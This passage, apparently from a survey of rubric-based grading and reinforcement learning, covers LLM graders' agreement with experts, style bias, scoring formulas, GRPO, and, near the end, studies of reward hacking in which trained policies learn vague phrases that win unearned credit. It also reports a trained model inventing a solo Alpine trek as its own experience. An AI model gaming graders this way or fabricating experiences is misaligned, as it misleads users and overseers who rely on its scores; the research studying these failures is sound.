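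Earlier research found that models prefer text from their own family. Lin found no sign of this, as the two families' average scores differed by about 0.01 whichever family graded. A broader preference for machine writing looks like the bigger problem. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts ranked human drafts of literature reviews first. A Qwen model judged the same drafts for overall usefulness. In Elo ratings based on its choices, where higher is better, the human drafts scored 310 and GPT-5.2's scored 2,490. Qwen and GPT-5.2 come from different companies, so a preference for its own family can't explain the gap. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the novelty of AI-generated hypotheses at 6.67 and that of the scientists' own at 4.36, a difference that the expert ratings did not support.

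### Agreement with experts

To test a grader, a developer can have experts judge a sample of answers and count how often the grader gives the same verdict. The count can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose one in ten answers to the charity director invents a figure. A grader that reports "no invented figure" every time, without reading anything, will agree with the experts 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

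$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. For the lazy grader both are 0.9, so kappa is 0.

Norman and colleagues found that raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for all 21 graders on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. The grader with the highest kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. Chance can't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78 if people chose the first answer, the second and a tie equally often. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, because raw agreement leaves out every pair that people called a tie.

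The same graders varied much more on JudgeBench, where the labels mark which answer is objectively correct. Their kappa scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, compared with 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place to twentieth. A developer grading advice therefore can't rely on a leaderboard built from mathematics and code.

An agreement figure also doesn't show how many errors are false positives, which give credit for a criterion the answer doesn't meet, and how many are false negatives, which withhold credit the answer has earned. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested for both in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. For each of 493 medical criteria, a model wrote one answer meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The grader, Qwen2.5-7B, judged both answers correctly in 37.7% of cases, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. By their counts,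 it passed about 40% of the answers that should have failed and failed about 41% of those that should have passed. The grader was small and old, and another small model wrote the answers, so the results are weak evidence about the best current graders. But any developer can run the test at little expense.

Expert disagreement limits how good a grader can look. Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's grades had a reliability of 0.58, while the average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96, because individual quirks cancel out. The standard formula for this effect is

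$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where *r* is the reliability of one rater and *k* is the number of raters. Putting in 0.58 and 17 does give 0.96.

The formula helps in judging claims that a grader is as good as a person. On BenGER, a benchmark of German legal cases, three reviewers had a single-rater reliability of 0.63, and a model grader with a reference solution correlated with their average at 0.76. Their average has a reliability of about 0.84, so a fourth reviewer as good as the other three should correlate with it at roughly √(0.63 × 0.84), or 0.73. The grader therefore did about as well as one more human reviewer would, and the 0.76 doesn't show that it beat the reviewers.

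Matching the experts' average is less impressive when they disagree for good reasons. Nagl also reports a study of Thai bar-exam essays in which the grading rules didn't cover one point. Two of the three examiners read it one way and the third another, and both readings were defensible. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's, and none agreed with the dissenter. An adviser trained with such a grader would learn to favor the majority view even when a minority view is also defensible.

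### Consistent graders that make the same mistakes

Repeating a grading run shows whether the grader is stable, but a stable grader can still be wrong. One that always chose the first answer, for example, would be perfectly repeatable without judging quality at all. Qwen 3 8B had the highest test-retest reliability that Norman and colleagues measured, 0.992, but it also had the worst position bias, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

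Rao and Callison-Burch found that agreement between different graders can be nearly as misleading. They used nine sets of answers with human labels. On all seven sets that had graded scales, the graders agreed more with one another than with people. For HelpSteer2, a collection of replies from AI assistants, agreement measured by weighted kappa averaged 0.66 among graders and 0.31 between graders and people.

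Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 84 errors on those scales about which Jev was most confident and checked the three language models' verdicts. In 96.0% of cases the language models had given the same wrong verdict, whereas independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. For the Decider's confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same companies repeated Jev's errors almost as often. Shared errors weaken panels, which rely on one grader's mistakes cancelling another's. When they pooled the verdicts, no panel was reliably better than its best member.

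Some of these errors may come from the labels. In most cases where several people had rated an item that Jev got confidently wrong, the raters had disagreed with each other. Rao and Callison-Burch also suspect that the human raters followed conventions the criteria didn't mention. On essays by English learners, 36% of the human scores were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4% of the scores from Jev and the three language models. A rubric writer could fix that by describing what a top essay looks like.

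Two comparisons with baselines that ignore the text are harder to explain away. On HelpSteer2, giving every reply the same marks matched the human labels 60% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the three language models did. On a set of answers to everyday questions, knowing only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer was enough to predict 68% of the labels, and no grader did significantly better. So human labels can depend on things other than the named criterion, and a grader can match them for the wrong reason.

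### Changing the style and keeping the substance

A more direct test is to change how an answer sounds and see whether its score changes. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, took 600 research ideas from machine-learning papers and had DeepSeek-V3 write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making it longer, grander or more confident. Others changed the content by removing the idea's support, introducing a logical flaw or adding real detail. A few changed both, such as a hollow idea in visionary language. Six graders scored the versions with no background reading, with papers from the field, and with papers chosen for that idea.

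Ji and colleagues define three measures. The Style Bias Index is the average difference, ignoring its sign, between the score of a restyled version and that of a neutral paraphrase:

$$\mathrm{SBI} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl|\,J(\text{restyled}) - J(\text{paraphrase})\,\bigr|$$

(Their formula also subtracts a plain version's score from both terms, but this cancels out.) The Substance Recognition Rate is the share of pairs in which the version with better content gets the higher score. The Adversarial Win Rate is the share in which a strong idea in plain language scores higher than a weak one in persuasive language. Ties count as failures in both rates. The averages below are for the four general-purpose graders.

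| Set-up | Style Bias Index (lower is better) | Substance Recognition Rate | Adversarial Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 0.566 | 0.504 | 0.554 |
| Prompt tells the grader to allow for style | 0.581 | 0.551 | 0.571 |
| A language model adds notes on the style | 0.999 | 0.560 | 0.853 |
| A trained model adds notes on the style | 0.501 | 0.759 | 0.899 |

On their own, these graders scored the better content higher only about half the time, and telling them to allow for style made little difference. Giving them notes from a separate model that Ji and colleagues had trained to identify the style helped much more. An untrained version of that model overcorrected, so scores varied with style more than before.

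The six models behind these averages differed widely, and none was a leading model. Without background reading, Qwen3.5-4B picked the better content in 86% of pairs and Llama-3.1-8B in 2%. Human checkers found that about 7% of the sampled restylings had altered the content, so a little of the apparent style bias may be a legitimate response to those changes.

A low Style Bias Index is not enough to show that a grader is good, because a grader can get one by giving nearly everything the same score. OpenReviewer, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned to review scientific papers, did this when it read papers from the field. Its index was only 0.078, but it scored zero on both other measures.

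The wording of the rubric may also affect the grader's verdict. Bagaria and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the verdict from the text of the criterion, without seeing the answer. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. This could simply be because some criteria are harder than others and weak models usually fail the hard ones.

Bagaria and colleagues also reversed the criteria while keeping the answers the same. The verdict reversed for 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% from another. In most of the remaining cases, the grader marked both the original and reversed criteria "not met". Some of these paired verdicts could be correct, since an answer that never mentions aspirin neither recommends it nor advises against it. But a grader that applied the criteria should probably have reversed its verdict more often.

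### Meta's expert-aligned rubrics

*Aligning Autoresearch*, a study that Meta published in shorter form on its research blog in September 2026, found the same preference for machine prose in much stronger graders. Li and colleagues removed one section from published computer-science papers and had GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 4.8 write a replacement of about the same length. The same two models then compared each replacement with the original, in both orders. Depending on which model wrote and which graded, the graders chose the machine's section over the expert's in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When they used rubrics that GPT-5.6 had generated for each section, the machine's version scored higher every time.

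The rubrics were at fault because they listed the claims, methods and results a section should mention. They therefore rewarded sections that retold the whole paper and penalized the authors for what they had deliberately left out. A rubric for advice can easily have the same flaw, since experienced advisers leave a lot unsaid.

Li and colleagues repaired the rubrics by treating the expert text as the right answer. They started with a prompt for writing rubrics and measured how far the resulting rubrics scored the expert text above the machine text. They then had another model revise the prompt based on the failures, with instructions to look for real differences in quality and ignore superficial signs of human writing. They repeated this seven times, using sections from eight papers and checking the results on five others. On those five, the expert text began 4.2 points behind the machine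 text and finished as much as 2.76 points ahead. The improved rubrics rewarded economy and good selection over coverage.

A procedure like this could learn to detect human writing instead of good writing. Li and colleagues have some evidence against that. Although people wrote all the papers, the experts' lead over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for papers with high-quality writing and 0.37 for those with low-quality writing.

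They then used the rubrics to train a mid-sized model, Qwen3.5-27B. On a scale where human writing scores 10, its score for paper sections rose from 8.1 to 9.6, ahead of every leading model they tested. Its score for continuing stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2. It improved much less on Wikipedia articles, from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Li and colleagues partly blame the grader they used in training.

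Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) quotes Jason Weston, one of the senior researchers, as claiming to have "solved the AI slop problem", but points out that the human evidence consists of 38 judgments. In 18 of them, the researchers compared sections of their own papers without knowing which model had written which, and preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times. In the other 20, they compared story continuations and preferred the trained model 19 times. This is good evidence that training improved the model. But neither test compared it with the expert originals, so only the rubrics support the claim that it nearly matches human writers.

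Using the method for advice would require a large collection of advice known to be good. Li and colleagues could draw on published papers and prize-winning novelists, but good advice mostly stays private, and what gets published may be the advice that reads best.

### Why exams are easier to grade

Lin's exam study is the best evidence that the choice of grader hardly matters. It used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Two fairly cheap models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and then graded all the answers three times. Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variation in scores, compared with 0.2% for differences between the graders. Leading models gave almost the same scores as the cheap ones, and panels of six were no more reliable on average than panels of two.

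Lin then removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. With the full rubric, the reliability of a single grader was 0.880. With the official answer but not the criteria, it was 0.888. With neither, it fell to 0.628, scores rose by 7% of full marks, and reasoning effort began to matter. Graders could still tell the answers apart on a mathematics question, where they could work out the solution themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, the differences between answers shrank by about two thirds.

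No human marked these exams, so Lin's figures measure only how well the graders agreed with one another. Criteria may matter more for agreement with human examiners. In a study of German law exams that Nagl reviews, the grading scheme brought GPT-5's marks closer to the human markers' than the sample solution did, and both together brought them closest. The same additions made GPT-5.1 worse at matching the human markers.

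In the charity director's question, the grader can check only the arithmetic against an official answer, as it would on an exam. It has to judge for itself whether the risk of closing outweighs the needs of the families a second site would serve, much as Lin's graders had to when they no longer had the official answers.

Lin's essay questions are a closer match for advice, and the graders barely distinguished between the writers on them. Average scores for the six writers' essays were within 0.04 of one another on a scale from 0 to 1, even with a 26-level rubric. The essays may have been equally good, or the graders may have missed the differences, and Lin says only human markers could settle it. If the graders were the problem, training on such scores would give a policy little extra reward for writing a better essay.

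## Turning grades into a reward and training on it

After the grader judges each criterion, a formula combines the verdicts into a reward. The choice of formula can matter as much as the rubric, as the four answers to the charity director show. Answer A leaves out the pilot. Answer B covers everything but contains an invented figure. Answer C also contains an invented figure and recommends expanding without stating a level of confidence, and answer D is blank.

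### The scoring formula

A common formula adds the weights of the positive criteria an answer meets to the weights of the negative criteria it avoids, then divides by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs:

$$r = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, s_k \;+\; \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-s_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here *s<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the answer does what criterion *k* describes and 0 if it doesn't. The division keeps every reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

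The charity rubric has 16 points of positive criteria and 8 of negative ones, so the totals are out of 24. A earns 12 + 8 = 20, B earns 16 + 3 = 19, C earns 16 and D earns 8. Dividing by 24 gives rewards of 0.833, 0.792, 0.667 and 0.333.

So the blank page gets a third of the marks, and B is only 0.042 behind A despite its invented figure.

*Autorubric*, an open-source grading toolkit (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), instead subtracts penalties, divides by the positive weights alone, and raises any negative total to zero. The four rewards become 0.75, 0.688, 0.5 and 0. This looks fairer for the blank page, but it doesn't affect training on these four answers because of how the training algorithm uses the scores.

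### How GRPO uses the scores

Most of the studies below train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need a separate model to predict the expected reward.

Once the grader has scored a group of answers, here A to D, the algorithm converts each reward into an advantage, its distance from the group's average in standard deviations:

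$$z_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

The mean is 0.656 and the standard deviation is 0.196. A's advantage is therefore about 0.90, B's is 0.69, C's is 0.05 and D's is −1.65.

The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to increase the following quantity, which Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, write with an additional penalty for drifting from the reference model:

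$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\min\bigl(\rho_{i,t}\,z_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,z_i\bigr)$$

*G* is the number of answers, |*y<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of answer *i*, and ρ is a word's new probability divided by its old one. Making the words of A and B more probable raises the total, and so does making D less probable. D contains only the marker that ends a text, so the policy becomes less likely to stop before it has written anything. C's probability hardly changes. The clip limits the size of the step. If ε is 0.2, making a word in A more than 20% more probable before the policy writes its next answers does not raise the total any further.

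Every word in an answer carries the same advantage. GRPO therefore reinforces B's invented £6,000 a month just as it reinforces B's correct arithmetic.

An answer's advantage stays the same if every reward in the group rises by the same amount or doubles. Subtracting penalties takes 8 points off each total and divides by 16 instead of 24, so it leaves the four advantages here unchanged. The formulas differ for an answer worse than a blank page, such as one that invents a figure, tells the director to expand, and does nothing else. The first formula gives it 0, below D's 0.333. Rao and Callison-Burch's rule raises its total from −8 to 0, which ties it with D, so training can't teach the policy that writing nothing is better than making something up.

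Whether GRPO encourages B also depends on the rest of the group. Suppose the policy has improved, and a group contains two answers like A and two like B. The single point between A and B is now the only difference in score, so their advantages are 1 and −1, and the update makes the invented figure less likely. But if the grader overlooks one of A's other merits, the signs swap and the update makes the invented figure more likely. If all the answers get the same score, the policy learns nothing from the group.

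### Vetoes and gates

One remedy for B is a veto, which cancels any other credit when an answer fails a critical criterion. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) give 0 to any answer that opens by praising the user's question or praises itself. They also use milder methods, such as giving less extra credit for a quality once an answer has enough of it.

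A gate is a less drastic remedy. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sorts a rubric's criteria into a few groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every criterion in that group. For the charity, one group worth 10 points could require working out how long the reserves would last and inventing no figures. Another, also worth 10, could require naming the missing fact, saying what would change the advice and stating confidence. The pilot criterion could form its own group, worth 4. The table gives each answer's points out of 24, with its GRPO advantage in brackets.

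| Answer | Weighted sum | Veto on invented figures | Three gated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (0.90) | 20 (1.59) | 20 (1.33) |
| B | 19 (0.69) | 0 (−0.86) | 14 (0.57) |
| C | 16 (0.05) | 0 (−0.86) | 4 (−0.69) |
| D | 8 (−1.65) | 8 (0.12) | 0 (−1.20) |

The veto stops GRPO from reinforcing B, but it gives the blank page, D, a small positive advantage, because D keeps its 8 points while B and C lose theirs. A developer who uses a veto with this formula should give an answer credit for avoiding mistakes only if it meets at least one positive criterion. The gates fix the blank-page problem and widen the gap between A and B, but GRPO still reinforces B because B's other two groups make up for the one it loses.

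*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested gates by training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical prompts from RubricHub. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then scored the results against physician-written criteria. Neither this grader nor these criteria had been used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1, and training on a weighted sum lowered the score to 26.0. Gating the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, gave 34.9. Rewriting each group of criteria as a single description, with a condition that voids it, gave 36.8. The gates therefore reduced the damage from training but didn't prevent it.

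The researchers checked the incentives before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Under the weighted sum, deleting the key recommendation lowered the score by only 0.9 points out of 100, and naming an extra item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3. With gates, naming the item added nothing. Adding a needless high-risk test did not lower the score under the sum, but lowered it by 5.8 points under the rewritten groups, whose voiding conditions covered such faults.

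The gates didn't need to be strict. A version that gave partial credit for each group of criteria scored 36.3, about the same as the all-or-nothing version. Changing the weights in the ordinary sum left the score at 25.3, which fits Gunjal and colleagues' finding that weights made little difference. Putting every criterion into one all-or-nothing group matched the several-group version on the held-out criteria, but in about two thirds of the groups of answers, every answer received the same reward, so the policy had less to learn from.

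### One holistic score

The grader can also combine the criteria itself, by reading the whole rubric and giving the answer one score from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, and call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. Implicit aggregation produced their strongest results overall. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, it raised the score on held-out medical criteria from the weighted sum's 26.0 to 36.7 without any grouping or rewriting. In science, it recovered much less of the loss than rewritten groups did.

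A holistic grader can take into account how the criteria affect one another. For example, it might give B a lower score because the made-up donations ruin its calculation of how long the reserves would last, an interaction that weights on separate criteria can't express. But the developer can no longer tell which criteria lowered an answer's score, and the halo effect can return. Scoring in whole numbers from 1 to 10 also produces ties. If the grader gave both A and B an 8, GRPO would treat them as equally good.

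### Avoiding a single weighted sum

Lan and colleagues keep the weighted sum but apply it to only one class of criteria at a time. They sort HealthBench's criteria into accuracy, completeness, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality, and reward each class in turn. Easy gains in completeness then can't offset poor accuracy, at least while accuracy is the class being rewarded. They trained Qwen3 models on 4,000 HealthBench prompts, with the larger Qwen3-32B as the grader, and tested them on 1,000 others. Alternating beat the ordinary sum at all four model sizes, by 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen3-4B, for example, scored 0.716 instead of 0.690.

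They explain the gain by showing that averaging the classes reduces the variance of the reward, from between 0.16 and 0.20 for single classes to 0.10 for the sum. This can't be the whole explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which restores the spread. A smaller spread should matter mainly when it leaves more ties or lets grader noise hide real differences. The order of the classes also affected the results, so developers have one more setting to tune.

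Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the sum with a model from educational testing. In its standard form, the probability that an answer of quality *q* meets criterion *k* is

$$P(s_k = 1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_k(q-b_k)}}$$

where *b<sub>k</sub>* is the criterion's difficulty and *a<sub>k</sub>* is how sharply it separates better answers from worse ones. A small network predicts both numbers from the prompt and the criterion. The reward then depends on what the whole pattern of verdicts implies about *q*, so two answers with the same number of points can get different rewards. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. That is plausible for a physics problem, but less so for advice, which can be rigorous about money and careless about the people involved.

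*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) also uses the rubric for more than the final score. It groups criteria by the capability they test, gives the policy extra help with its weaker capabilities, and keeps the credit for each capability separate during the update. Its best result on science questions was 7.43 points above the untrained model.

### Rubrics against the same grader without them

The studies differ in their models, data and graders, so their scores aren't comparable. The most useful comparisons are within a study, especially those that test the same grader with and without a rubric.

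Gunjal and colleagues made such a comparison, using groups of 16 answers and GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Their policy scored 35.9% on HealthBench when trained with rubrics derived from reference answers, 31.7% when the grader could compare each answer with a reference answer, and 23.9% when the grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without one. Training the model to imitate expert answers directly gave 20.4%. Rubrics therefore added 4.2 points over grading with a reference answer and 12 points over an unaided rating.

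In another experiment with model-written medical rubrics and several graders, the rubrics' advantage over unaided ratings was smaller. It was 2.6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.1 with Qwen-14B, but 4.7 with the weakest grader, Qwen-7B. GPT-4o-mini also scored the main HealthBench tests, so some of the gains there may reflect its own preferences. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, rubric training beat training on unaided ratings by up to a relative 7%. This gain is less open to that objection because the questions have an answer key.

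*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) found a similar benefit for following instructions. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote checklists for 130,000 user requests after seeing answers of varying quality. It then scored two answers to each request, giving each answer 25 scores from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, which the researchers averaged. If a program could check an item, such as a required keyword, they averaged in the program's result.

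The method uses direct preference optimization, not GRPO, to train the policy to favor the better of two answers. The weighted total only determines which answer is better. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one item. In early trials, some policies had learned to describe an answer instead of giving one, so the researchers gave every checklist an item that requires a direct response.

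The table compares three sources of reward for training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: a 72-billion-parameter grader with a checklist, the same grader without one, and Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences.

| Test | Before training | Grader alone | Skywork | Checklists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FollowBench | 71.4 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 75.3 |
| InFoBench | 78.1 | 76.1 | 82.0 | 84.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 51.0 | 55.1 | 54.6 |

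The clearest gains are on these three tests, where models do much of the scoring. On IFEval, where programs check the answers, the checklist-trained policy rose from 75.0 to 77.3 under lenient scoring but only from 72.5 to 72.6 under strict scoring. The checklists were worse than Skywork at predicting which of two answers people prefer but gave more consistent results in training, so agreement with human preferences is an incomplete guide to how well a reward will work.

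### Writing, style and trade-offs

Huang and colleagues applied rubrics to writing and emotional intelligence. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics from people and models and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 5,000 examples. Its average on seven tests rose from 65.29 to 70.50, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3 averaged 68.08. Over a third of the gain came from Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges creative writing.

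Some scores fell after training, including IFEval, from 83.55 to 81.70, and a programming test, from 63.77 to 59.43. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested the released model independently and found a similar pattern, with better results on Arena-Hard but worse results on IFEval and another instruction-following test. Huang and colleagues call this a seesaw. Training on creativity and empathy alone lowered IFEval by 5.9 points, while training on instructions alone lowered an emotional intelligence test by 2.2. They reduced the conflict by training on instructions first and open-ended tasks afterwards.

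One of Huang and colleagues' examples is a warning for anyone who wants trustworthy advice. They trained a model with a rubric for plain narrative that rewards concrete physical detail and penalizes anything that sounds like AI. Asked when in its life it had felt most alive, the original model answered that it has no personal experiences and offered to help the user think about the question. The trained model described the third day of its solo trek through the Swiss Alps. Huang and colleagues present this as an improvement in style, but the trek is invented, and the rubric had no criterion against inventing facts.

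Developers have also used rubrics to train much larger models. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) describes training an open model with a trillion parameters. For subjective tasks, the training supplements comparisons among groups of answers with a set of rubrics called RubriX.

### Research plans that experts preferred

The study closest to strategic advice is *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), mostly by researchers at Meta. It trains a model to write a research plan for a given goal, such as making software documentation easier for language models to use. A model extracted 6,872 goals from published machine-learning papers, along with ten criteria for each. The model being trained, Qwen3-30B, was given only the goal. A frozen copy of the same model graded the plans and was also given the criteria and a reference plan, which made grading easier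 than planning.

A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also satisfied seven general guidelines, including that it be specific, justified and free of overlooked flaws. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter policy, Claude Sonnet 4 judged that plans met 29.7% of criteria when the training grader applied these guidelines, compared with 19.8% when it checked only whether the plan addressed each criterion. Claude applied the same guidelines in its own grading, which favors the policy trained with them. The reward also dropped by one point if a plan exceeded 750 words, so even an otherwise perfect plan over that limit would get 0.

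Goel and colleagues then paid 25 machine-learning researchers for 225 hours of work comparing plans from before and after training. The plans covered 100 goals, and three researchers judged each goal. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 before training. The trained model's plans won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the stated requirements and 72.5% on soundness, but only 43.7% on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, because training had made the plans more elaborate.

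This is stronger evidence than any of the model-scored gains, and the losses are just as informative as the wins. A policy trained this way might give a small charity a more thorough plan that its staff would find harder to carry out. The training grader judged that the plans were becoming more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they were becoming less efficient. The experts assessed plans on paper, so their verdicts don't show which ones would have worked. Goel and colleagues also report gains of 12% to 22% in medicine and other sciences, but a panel of three leading models scored those. In machine learning, that panel agreed only modestly with the experts, with a kappa of about 0.30.

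### Higher scores with shorter answers

The 750-word limit was there because rubric rewards tend to make answers longer, but Rao and Callison-Burch got higher scores and shorter answers without a limit. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 320 prompts with complicated instructions. Each prompt had about seven criteria, which experts had checked. Gemini 3 Flash graded the answers, at a total cost of about $12 for 50 training steps. After 25 steps, the average score on 81 other prompts had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of perfect scores had risen from 21 to 30. The average answer had shrunk from 1,097 to 733 tokens (words or word fragments).

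The 25-step version was the best of ten that Rao and Callison-Burch tested on those same 81 prompts, so the gain is probably somewhat inflated. Answer length had no clear trend over the whole run. When GPT-5.4-mini graded a fresh set of answers from both models, the gain was 0.023, small enough to be chance. Even so, the run is a counterexample to the idea that rubric scores can rise only if answers get longer. Raising scores without adding length may be easier when criteria are about following exact instructions than in open-ended advice, since extra text often breaks an instruction.

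## How training games the rubric and how to notice

Suppose a developer trains a policy on the charity rubric and thousands of others, and the average training reward rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The reward alone doesn't show which of three things happened. The answers may be better. The policy may have found phrases that the grader wrongly rewards, such as "a cautious first step would be wise", which earns the points for a pilot without describing one. Or the grader may apply every criterion correctly while the answers get worse in ways the rubric doesn't cover.

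### Credit the answer hasn't earned

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate grader errors from gaps in the rubric. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts with RubricHub rubrics. In each field, one run used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, without affecting the reward. Any difference between the two scores comes from the graders.

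The table compares three candidate graders with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained model. The figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Grader | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly rejected | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3 | 6.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1 | 1.0 | 31.0 | 1.5 |

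Training can make these errors more common, because the policy learns to write more of whatever wins credit. Mahmoud and colleagues track this with the exploitation rate, the share of newly won credit that the panel rejects:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

*N<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if the training grader credits criterion *k* now but didn't at the previous check, 25 training steps earlier. *J<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if all three panel members reject that credit. The sums cover every criterion for every test prompt. For example, suppose the only new credits are for one answer to the charity director, which the grader now credits with naming the missing fact (4 points), comparing the expansion with a pilot (4) and saying what would change the advice (3). If the whole panel rejects only the credit for the pilot comparison, the rate is 4/11, or 36%. If at least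 one panel member accepts that credit too, the rate is 0.

With the weak grader, the exploitation rate rose over the run from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weak grader in medicine, so the problem isn't limited to the smallest model.

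The rate is a share of new credit, so it can rise only because real improvements run out. HealthBench scores are some independent evidence that the answers did get worse. The weak-grader policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The strong-grader policy finished at 0.316.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 describe why the grader went wrong in each of 53,447 cases, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three kinds of error were about equally common. In 36.0% of cases, the grader accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, the criterion might require a small, reversible pilot, and the answer might suggest a small pilot without making it reversible. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer only implied. It might, for example, accept "Much depends on your future income" as a warning that the funder may not renew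 the grant. In the remaining 29.4%, the grader accepted something on the right topic that missed the specific point, such as a general paragraph about reserves instead of the number of months they would last.

The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. Telling graders to be strict doesn't seem to be enough, because the prompt already included an instruction to reject a criterion if any part of it was unmet. Splitting compound criteria would at least prevent the first kind of error.

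The panel members are also models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with medical and science experts on a separate set of answers. Panel members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement with the experts and passes and fails count equally. The weak grader scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, while the strong grader scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel. Some of the 15% to 21% may therefore be the panel's mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues call their rates conservative because a credit counts as wrong only if all three members reject it, but this rule prevents fewer mistakes if models make the same errors, as Rao and Callison-Burch found. The difference between the weak and strong graders is more reliable than any single percentage, though each setting had only one training run.

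### Missing content and favored phrases

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) uses the term "vacuous credit" for an extreme version of the second error, in which a grader credits a criterion that nothing in the answer could meet. In the paper's example, a patient with a stent asks how often to have checkups and whether that varies by region. To meet the criterion, the model must ask where the patient lives. It states only that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader still credits the criterion.

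To measure how common this is, researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit in training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that met the criterion, leaving the generic statements. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 instead deleted the generic statements and left the required content, the two graders gave credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate by only 11 points more than deleting the generic statements.

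These rates are much higher than the 10.3% in the table above, partly because Fan and Yoon started with answers that had already won credit. Some deletions may also have left enough in the answer to justify the credit. But the test is easy to copy and doesn't require a panel to judge the original answer's quality.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study a different kind of grader error, a taste for certain features of an answer. They write the grader's score as

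$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon$$

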